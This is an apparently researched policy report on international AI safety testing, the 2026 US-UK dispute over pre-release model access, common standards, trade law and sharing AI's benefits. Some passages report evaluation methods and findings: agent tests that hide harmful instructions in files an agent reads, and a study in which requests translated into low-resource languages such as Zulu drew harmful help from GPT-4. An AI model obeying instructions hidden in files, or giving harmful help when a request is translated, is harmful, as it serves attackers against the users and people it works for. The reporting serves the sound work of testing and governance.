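| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Privacy, crime, intellectual property, resistance to jailbreaks; hacking | 10, from English and French to Farsi and Telugu |
| July 2025 | Several open and closed models, not named | Agents' handling of fraud and sensitive information; hacking | 9, including Hindi, Japanese and Kiswahili |

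The first exercise gives the clearest comparison between institutes, because the American, British and Singaporean teams ran the same model on the same public tests. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that the model scored 96.4 percent in mathematics when the American team tested it, 94.8 percent for the British team and 89.9 percent for the Singaporean team. The teams exchanged code and logs and found that they had set different limits on the length of answers and extracted the final answer in different ways. Singapore's corrected score for the same model was 96.2 percent.

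The reading test produced a wider gap, which debugging could not remove. It includes questions the text can't answer, to see whether a model invents an answer. The American team scored the model at 82.7, the Singaporean team at 77.5 and the British team at 73.3. The Americans had asked the model to reason step by step and spent time improving the instructions they gave it, while the other teams used basic instructions. If a law had set the pass mark at 80, the model would have passed in the United States and failed in Britain and Singapore, even though all three laboratories had done their work properly. A common standard would therefore have to specify how much effort testers put into getting good answers from a model, as well as which questions they ask.

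For the February 2025 hacking tests, the institutes agreed on instructions in advance and used the same software, which made the results quicker to review. Grading became the main difficulty. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that automated graders gave fairly similar results across languages, but human reviewers found errors, especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. The reviewers also disagreed with each other, despite detailed guides.

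Agents made grading even harder. In the July exercise, Singapore gave two models 156 tasks in each language. Some tasks were openly malicious, and others hid a harmful instruction in a file the agent had to read. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger model behaved safely in 33 to 57 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one in 14 to 35 percent. Each figure comes from a single run. With 156 tasks, a score near 46 percent has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so many of the differences between languages could be due to chance.

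Two other models acted as judges, and on average they disagreed with human annotators in about 23 and 28 percent of cases. They disagreed most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In one task, a user told the agent to move money from stolen accounts, and the judges classed the request as harmless. Human annotators also had trouble deciding some cases, such as whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

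In the hacking part of the exercise, the models ran into faults in the test computers on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*. They could still have solved those tasks another way, but their scores may have been too low. A country that relied on another laboratory's scores could therefore underestimate the models' hacking ability because of faults in that laboratory's computers.

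These exercises have made methods more consistent, which is a necessary first step. They gave the institutes little practice handling confidential information, since the first two used models anyone could download. They also left some members dependent on others. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the July test, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring tools. Neither Kenya nor Canada is documented as having run a model in any of the three exercises, though the records don't show whether this was their choice.

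An institute that only translates and annotates in a joint exercise can't rerun a test when it doubts the result. Adan and colleagues therefore want every participant to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part of the work. They found no published joint exercise after July 2025.

### The dispute over British access

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. He added that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

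On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until American officials had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. It isn't clear that the request explains the Mythos decision three weeks earlier, although a senior American official said such reviews were the policy for every new frontier model.

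CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* reports that the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. The concern is reasonable for a model that can find unknown flaws in software, because every additional organisation with access is another possible source of a leak. But British hospitals and banks use much of the same software. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that governments and companies around the world took websites offline on 22 October after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a common programming language. A purely American review leaves allies less time to prepare for such a discovery.

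The Trump administration dropped its request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models. He named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but the reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so his statement doesn't establish that British testers ever received Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express quotes him as saying that a country reliant on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

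Britain's AI testing institute is one of the most capable in the world, but it has no guaranteed access to companies' models. CEPA's article, whose author held a fellowship sponsored by Google, credits the institute with finding more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, all of which OpenAI fixed before release. Such work gives developers a good reason to cooperate. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the institute can't compel a company to share a model. The extra £120 million the government promised in October will pay for staff and equipment but won't give the institute a right of access.

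Many members of the electrical scheme both make products and test them, so they have something to exchange. Britain has no major frontier developer under its own control, so it can't respond to an American refusal by withholding a comparable British model.

A law could make testing a condition of sale, which is partly how the EU's power to demand access to models on its market works. Such a law would be less useful for a model like Mythos 5.1, which only American organisations could use. A written agreement between the British and American governments could help more. It might let the United States review a model first but set a date by which Britain would receive either the model or the full American results. Britain could rely on those results only if its own experts could check them, for example by working alongside the American testers.

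### Three routes to common standards

Many countries could adopt the same standard from ISO and IEC, one of the forms of "regulatory interoperability" that Faveri and colleagues describe. Each national standards body has one vote in the two organisations' joint AI committee. An ISO draft normally passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members who vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. China and the United States both take part, so the result has wide legitimacy. But a standard that takes years to agree can't keep up with tests that may need to change every quarter.

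An American-led group could move faster because most leading developers are American. Sam Altman's proposed forum and Demis Hassabis's standards body would both start with such a group. Other countries would get tests written by people who have seen the newest models, but they might have little say in the pass mark or in who receives the results, which the British dispute makes a practical worry. American support for a global system is also uncertain. When Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "single set of global principles and standards" in September, President Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

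China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with membership open to all states and a headquarters provisionally planned for Shanghai. The proposal focuses largely on helping developing countries build and use AI. The action plan China published at the same time relies on existing bodies for standards, including ISO, IEC and the UN's telecommunications agency, so this route could contribute to the ISO one. Open membership would give more countries a say than an American-led group would, but not access to American models, and American developers are unlikely to give unreleased models to a body based in Shanghai.

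Countries without access to closed models can still learn how to test by practising on open-weight ones, as the network did. However, a result for an open model is only weak evidence about a more capable closed one.

### What trade law requires

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade lets governments set product rules for safety or national security, but the rules must not discriminate against imports or restrict trade more than necessary. Governments must base them on relevant international standards unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate. A rule that pursues a legitimate aim and follows such a standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though other members can try to prove otherwise.

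A standard written by an invitation-only group would probably not have this effect. In a 2012 dispute between Mexico and the United States over "dolphin-safe" labels on tuna, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that an international standards body must be open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. The group behind the disputed standard admitted new countries only by invitation, so its standard did not count as international. ISO and IEC have a much stronger claim to be open, and an American-led AI group would have to admit any interested WTO member to make the same claim. China's organisation might be open enough but would also need recognised work in standardisation.

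The agreement also requires a government to accept another member's test results whenever possible, even if the procedures differ, as long as it is satisfied that those procedures give equivalent assurance. It may first ask for proof that the foreign laboratory is competent, such as accreditation. If a country insisted that its own laboratory test every medical device containing AI, an exporter's government could ask why an accredited laboratory elsewhere isn't good enough. The importing country would often have a convincing answer, because laboratories still get different scores from the same model.

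These rules have large gaps for frontier AI. The agreement covers goods, such as medical devices and robots. A chatbot that customers use over the internet is more likely to count as a service. The WTO's services agreement has looser rules on technical standards, and they apply mainly to sectors a country has agreed to open. Governments can also invoke exceptions for essential security. A country that loses a case can appeal to the Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear appeals since 2019, so the dispute is often left unresolved. The goods agreement also would not have helped Britain in September, because it gives no government a right to test another country's unreleased products.

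## How do safety standards affect who benefits from advanced AI?

Britain's dispute with the White House was about access for testers, but most countries have a more basic worry about whether their hospitals, schools and companies will be able to use the most capable models, and on whose terms. Benefit sharing means deliberate measures to give countries or people outside the leading developers access to AI, its revenue or the means to use it.

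Safety standards can help or hinder the sharing of advanced AI's benefits. Governments can make compliance a condition of access to the technology, so that countries that regulate carefully receive a share of the benefits. But the cost of complying can exclude poorer countries. A standard could also require developers to share some of the benefits.

### What there is to share

Claire Dennis, Sam Manning and colleagues describe several forms of benefit sharing in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025). Countries can receive access to finished AI systems, part of the money that AI earns, training for their people, or resources such as computing power. The forms differ in who has control afterwards.

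| Form | Example | Who controls it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Clinics in Malawi get a hosted model at a discount | The developer, which can withdraw it |
| Computing power | A fund buys data-centre time for Kenyan researchers | The data centre's owner and its government |
| Revenue | A developer pays part of its profits into a fund | The recipient, once the money arrives |
| Skills | A testing institute trains foreign engineers | The recipient, unless the engineers emigrate |

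Commercial sales will not bring advanced AI to everyone who could benefit from it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) points out that developers may restrict access to stop others from imitating their models, and that these restrictions can also block socially valuable uses. The paper suggests a "Frontier AI Collaborative", an international body that would acquire or develop AI systems for people the market neglects. It would pool money from member states and development programmes, and work with local businesses and governments to find out what people need.

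*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives two reasons why countries might be owed a share of AI's benefits. The first is that everyone bears some of the risk from AI, so everyone should share in the benefits. The second is a deal like the Nagoya Protocol, under which countries that provide plants or microbes for research receive part of what others gain from them. If the claim rests on shared risk, a country is entitled to its share however it regulates AI, but under a deal it must offer something in return, which in most proposals is safe regulation.

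### Access as a reward

The best-known bargain of this kind is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. In return, they are promised the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge for peaceful uses. The five recognised nuclear powers also promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

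*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a bargain called jurisdictional certification. An International AI Organization would certify states, not companies. To get a certificate, a state would have to adopt international minimum standards in its own law and show that it can enforce them. In one version, the state would license each large model, its developer, and big data centres. The example threshold for a large model is 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's. Data centres would have to refuse unlicensed customers and account for the chips they buy.

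Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They could also refuse to sell those states specialised chips and other AI inputs. The organisation could make these bans a condition of certification, because governments that want a treaty violator punished are often reluctant to lose trade by doing it themselves. Once the bans were in national law, a government would have to act to avoid enforcing them. But Trager and colleagues concede that if a few large markets left, other states could follow one after another.

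The import ban would also be hard to apply. A port inspector can check where a ship is registered, but can't tell which AI model helped design a gearbox or wrote the software in a heart monitor. The plan acknowledges that software is harder to control than physical products. At first, the ban would probably work best for products that companies openly sell as AI.

In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack describe an international organisation that a poorer state could ask to monitor its companies, while the state kept the power to punish them. This organisation, or a separate one, would also share safe AI technology. They suggest that a few major countries could start the system with only partial agreement on standards, and that these countries' trade rules would then draw in others.

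Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reports that heads of government and AI companies discussed a similar idea at the G7 summit on 17 June 2026. An international forum, possibly led by the United States, could set standards for advanced models. Chris Lehane of OpenAI hoped such standards would help secure "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models". The week before, the Trump administration had cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, citing security. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the proposed forum to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial regulators but can't compel them.

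Sam Altman proposed a US-led international forum on AI standards in the Financial Times on 1 July. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), the forum would analyse risks, set standards and make AI available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". Axios reports that it would certify countries as well as companies, and use access to models and markets as leverage.

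SiliconANGLE calls enforcement the open question, because inspectors can examine an aircraft or a nuclear plant but can see little of what happens inside a data centre. The forum would also have to decide whether countries that follow the rules will get access. The June cut-off didn't punish any country for lax regulation. Three months later the White House asked companies to withhold new models from Britain's testers, although Britain had cooperated more closely than almost any other country. A government that expects to lose access for reasons beyond its control has less reason to pay for compliance.

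### Why a state might stay out

Suppose access to frontier models is worth 100 units a year to a country. Open-weight models, which it can download without joining anything, are worth 80. Meeting the standards costs 30. Joining would therefore give the country 100 − 30 = 70, which is less than the 80 it gets from open-weight models, so it stays out.

Let *A* be the value of access, *S* the value of the substitutes, *C* the cost of compliance and *B* the value of any shared benefits. The country joins if

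*A* + *B* − *C* > *S*

With these figures, *B* must be more than 10. The organisers could also make compliance cheaper or make staying out more expensive.

| What the organisers do | Joining is worth | Staying out is worth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70 | 80 | Stays out |
| Add shared benefits worth 15 | 85 | 80 | Joins |
| Cut compliance costs to 15 by monitoring companies for the country | 85 | 80 | Joins |
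| Restrict trade, which costs outsiders 15 | 70 | 65 | Joins |

Trade restrictions leave the country with 70, less than it could have had outside before the restrictions, though they may look like the cheapest option for the organisers. Its government would have good reason to comply as little as possible and leave when it could. With shared benefits or cheaper monitoring, the country gets 85 and has a benefit to protect.

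The shared benefits must be larger if access is unreliable. If there is a one-in-four chance that the supplier cuts the country off and it falls back on open-weight models, access is worth 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 80 = 95, so the shared benefits must exceed 15 instead of 10. Better open-weight models would also raise this threshold. If they were worth 95 and access were secure, the shared benefits would have to exceed 25.

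The example leaves out the safety that a country gains from its own rules, which alone might justify joining. It also suggests that the leading states only lose by sharing. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites a suggestion by Dennis and colleagues that sharing may appeal to leading states that want more of the world market. An American company that supplies discounted models to fifty countries may gain customers who would otherwise use a competitor's.

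### The record in nuclear power, aviation and finance

Sharing civilian nuclear technology sometimes helped states move towards the weapons it was supposed to prevent. Canada supplied India with a research reactor in the 1950s for peaceful use, and India used it to make the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test. *Spreading Temptation* (Matthew Fuhrmann, 2009) examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements from 1950 to 2000 and found that countries receiving such help were more likely to begin weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, 2014) found a similar link for IAEA technical aid related to the nuclear fuel cycle.

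In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller disputes the general conclusion, finding that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Such programmes give a state technical ability, but they also make a secret weapons effort easier to detect and give the state more to lose from sanctions. The findings are partly compatible because the studies measured different things. A country can sign agreements or receive fuel-cycle aid without building a power station that depends on foreign fuel.

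Access to AI is easier to control than a reactor on another country's soil, because a developer can host a model on its own computers, watch for misuse and cut off a customer. Sharing the weights is closer to handing over the reactor. The control that hosting provides is a good reason to begin with hosted access and narrow tools, such as a system that identifies crop diseases. But customers can still use distillation to copy some of a hosted model's abilities, so hosting slows the spread of dangerous abilities without fully preventing it.

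Nuclear powers also weakened their own bargain. In 2008 the group of countries that controls nuclear exports allowed its members to sell reactors and fuel to India, which had never joined the treaty. India got much of the reward without accepting the treaty's main obligation. Members of an AI forum would be tempted to make a similar exception if a strategically important country refused to join.

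Civil aviation comes closest to jurisdictional certification. Since 1992, the FAA has rated how well foreign governments oversee their airlines. If a country gets the lower rating, its airlines can't add flights to the United States, and U.S. airlines can't sell seats on those airlines' flights under their own codes. The FAA downgraded India in January 2014 and restored its rating in April 2015. Mexico, downgraded in 2021, took more than two years to regain its rating, and Thailand, downgraded in 2015, took more than nine.

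These cases suggest that governments respond when they have valuable routes to lose, though some take a long time. They don't show how many accidents the ratings prevented. The penalty also affects careful companies, since a Mexican airline with an excellent safety record couldn't add American routes until its government improved. Certifying states for AI would be unfair in the same way to a responsible developer in a badly regulated country.

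The UN's aviation agency, ICAO, helps countries as well as inspecting them. Trager and colleagues describe how, after a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained staff on site. France, Britain and Singapore donated courses. ICAO later reported that the country had resolved a significant safety concern. An AI certifier would need to offer similar help, or its ratings would mostly reflect how wealthy governments are.

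Researchers have measured the effects most thoroughly in finance. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, keeps a public "grey list" of countries with weak controls on money laundering and terrorist financing. Banks and investors become more careful with listed countries, although the FATF does not directly order banks to stop dealing with them. Using data on 89 emerging and developing countries, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021) that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki found that listed countries received up to 10 percent fewer international payments.

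The size of the effect is uncertain because countries often enter the list when other things are also going wrong. An earlier study by Olga Balakina, Angelo D'Andrea and Donato Masciandaro found that blacklisting had no general effect on bank flows. The evidence that governments react is better. Julia Morse found that listed countries criminalised terrorist financing faster than others.

Passing a law is easier than enforcing it. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, reported in 2022 that 76 percent of countries had satisfactorily adopted its recommendations, up from 36 percent in 2012, but that many still had trouble putting them into effect. FATF therefore also judges countries on eleven practical outcomes. Jurisdictional certification for AI would need a similar assessment, since a parliament could copy a model AI law in a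 month but take years to find people who can enforce it.

Grey-listing is powerful because nearly every country depends on foreign banks. An import ban on AI products would hurt a country that exports software but have little effect on one that exports copper and coffee. A share of AI's benefits is likely to be a stronger incentive for the second country than the threat of a ban.

### Two tiers and one supplier

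Critics of conditional access argue that it would divide the world into states that make the rules and states that must follow them to get a share of the benefits. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty created such a division by recognising as nuclear powers only states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Trager and colleagues prefer the model of the IAEA's board, which reserves seats for the states currently most advanced in nuclear technology. Under that model, a country that became a leading AI developer could gain influence later. This is fairer than a fixed date, but it offers little to countries that will never have a frontier developer. The plan would also give some board seats to states without frontier developers, but this would help them only if they could win votes on the board.

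*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes that member states develop the most advanced AI together under a treaty and distribute the benefits equitably among themselves. States outside the leading group would have some say in what the consortium built as well as who could use it. But its researchers would have to pass security checks to prevent misuse, and the paper acknowledges that this may require more selective participation. Countries whose experts failed the checks could end up voting on the budget without having any researchers in the consortium.

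The leading states, for their part, object that inspectors could carry secrets home. Trager and colleagues mention a belief that some states used the IAEA this way, and therefore propose that each government supervise its own companies while the international body checks the government. This protects the secrets, but the rest of the world must then trust the American regulator to be strict with American companies. The FAA's supervision of Boeing is a reason to be cautious about that.

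The events of 2026 most strongly support the objection about dependence on one country. A hospital system that relies on a hosted American model can lose it overnight, as foreign users of Mythos and Fable did in June. Supporters of an American-led forum can reply that such cut-offs already happen, and that agreed rules would at least make them more predictable. That would be true if the rules also limited the United States. For example, they could require notice, written reasons and time to correct a fault before any cut-off, with an exception for real emergencies. Altman's proposal would need similar terms to give other governments what Lehane said they wanted.

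Countries can also protect themselves against losing access by using more than one supplier and keeping an open-weight model ready for essential services. Money and training are safer than hosted access, because engineers keep their skills even if a foreign government cuts off the service.

### When compliance costs too much

Fixed costs are a greater burden on small markets, just as they are on small companies. Suppose a country requires its own assessment of each new model, at $500,000. A developer will pay if it expects to earn $400 million there, but if it expects to earn only $400,000, it will stay away and the country's residents will have no access to a model that may be safe. Small countries therefore have the most to gain from accepting foreign test results, provided that those tests cover the languages their residents speak and the ways they use AI.

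Exporters in poorer countries have to pay to meet other countries' standards. In *The Cost of Compliance with Product Standards for Firms in Developing Countries* (2005), Keith Maskus, Tsunehiro Otsuki and John Wilson studied companies in 16 developing countries. The average company had fixed costs of about $425,000 to meet foreign standards, or 4.7 percent of its value added. The companies made ordinary goods, so the figure is only a rough guide for software firms, but a Kenyan start-up that adapts a model for farmers abroad would also have to pay to meet foreign standards.

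Forecasts can overstate how much a strict standard will reduce trade. In 2001 Otsuki, Wilson and Mirvat Sewadeh estimated that, compared with an international standard, a strict European limit on aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould, would save about 1.4 lives per billion people a year and cut African exports of cereals, dried fruit and nuts by 64 percent, or $670 million. When Bo Xiong and John Beghin later examined groundnut exports, they found no significant effect from the limit. Domestic supply problems seemed to matter more. AI regulators should therefore check whether a standard or something more basic, such as unreliable electricity, is keeping a country's companies out of the market.

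Weak representation makes unsuitable rules more likely. About three-quarters of ISO's members are developing countries, but a member has little influence unless it can pay an expert to attend years of meetings. Representation is worse outside the formal standards bodies. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a UN advisory body examined seven international AI initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries belonged to all of them, and 118 belonged to none.

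The people missing from these meetings may also get less protection. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023) tested harmful requests translated into less widely used languages, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. GPT-4 gave harmful help with 79 percent of the requests in at least one of these languages, compared with less than 1 percent in English. Developers have had three years to fix that weakness, but a standard that requires testing only in English would not reveal whether they had. A delegate from South Africa would be more likely than one from Norway to ask for tests in Zulu.

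Capacity building is the usual proposal for helping states with fewer resources take part in standard-setting and testing. The UN body proposed a global fund for AI and a network of training centres. Smaller measures could include paying delegates' salaries during a drafting project or letting Kenya's institute run the model in the next joint test. The monitoring service in Trager and colleagues' plan would save a small state from building its own technical agency. But a state that relied on it permanently might never learn enough to challenge the organisation's findings, so the service should also train local staff.

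### Could an auditor check that benefits are shared?

UN members have often promised to spread the benefits of AI. The General Assembly adopted an American-led resolution on safe AI for sustainable development in March 2024 and a Chinese-led one on capacity building that July. Both are nonbinding and ask states to help developing countries. The Global Digital Compact, which followed in September 2024, includes some targets an outsider could check, such as connecting all schools to the internet by 2030, but its passages on sharing AI are less specific.

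The newest such text is a British one, the ten Dumfries House Principles, published on 4 December 2026 by the Ditchley Foundation, which runs discussions on international affairs. The principles grew out of a private meeting King Charles held in September and confidential talks afterwards (Constantin, 2026, *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*). Contributors included people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon.

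ABP Live's *Britain’s King Charles celebrates new set of ‘Humane Principles for AI’* lists all ten principles, which describe AI as essential to progress and caution at the frontier as common sense. Under these principles, AI must serve people and the environment, and those with power over it must be accountable. Humans must also remain accountable where the stakes are highest. The principles apply to both the physical and digital worlds, and AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design. Its benefits and burdens should be shared fairly, and it should create fulfilling work and widen access to education.

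24 Chasa's *Крал Чарлз III приветства приемането на 10 принципа за по-добро регулиране*, a Bulgarian report based on AFP, says the full text calls for strict testing before deployment and international red lines, especially on biological weapons. The text would also have people make the final decisions on taking a life, passing sentence or refusing medical treatment. The National quotes a line giving developers and deployers "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms".

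| What the principles ask for | What an auditor could check | What someone must decide first |
|---|---|---|
| Strict tests before deployment | Whether the test reports predate the release | How strict is strict enough |
| Human decisions on life, sentencing and treatment | Who approved each decision, and how long they took | How much thought a real decision requires |
| Proportionate responsibility for harm | What the contracts and insurance cover | Each party's proper share |
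| Fair sharing of benefits and burdens | Prices, languages and release dates by country | Which distribution is fair |

According to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), the foundation intends to offer values and limits for judging hard choices, not to prescribe a regulatory system. It would therefore be unreasonable to fault the principles for lacking pass marks. Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, says engineers must put them into practice by deciding who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, and by testing, verifying and monitoring the system.

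Writing requirements that auditors can check is much easier for safety than for fairness. A standards committee could require a developer to offer its model in every certified country within 90 days of release, at a price no higher than in its home market, and to publish safety results in the twenty most used languages. An auditor could check all of this from records. But a clinic in Malawi might still be far from able to afford that price, and a company could comply without improving anyone's life there. Measures of well-being, such as those in the IEEE standards, would be closer to the real aim, but changes in them would be much harder to attribute to one developer.

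Profit is the easiest benefit to audit because accountants already check it. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe, Peter Cihon and colleagues propose that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. In one illustrative schedule, a company pays nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent on profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, and higher rates above that. If world output were $100 trillion, a company with a profit of $500 billion would pay 1 percent of $400 billion, or $4 billion. A company with a profit below the first threshold of $100 billion would owe nothing, even if its products greatly changed people's lives.

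Such a promise could form part of an international agreement on safety. WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to use Britain's presidency of the G20 to prepare an agreement on AI for leaders to ratify in Manchester in November 2027. The G20 includes China, India, Brazil and South Africa as well as the G7 countries, so states that mainly use other countries' models will have more say there than they had at the lunch in June.
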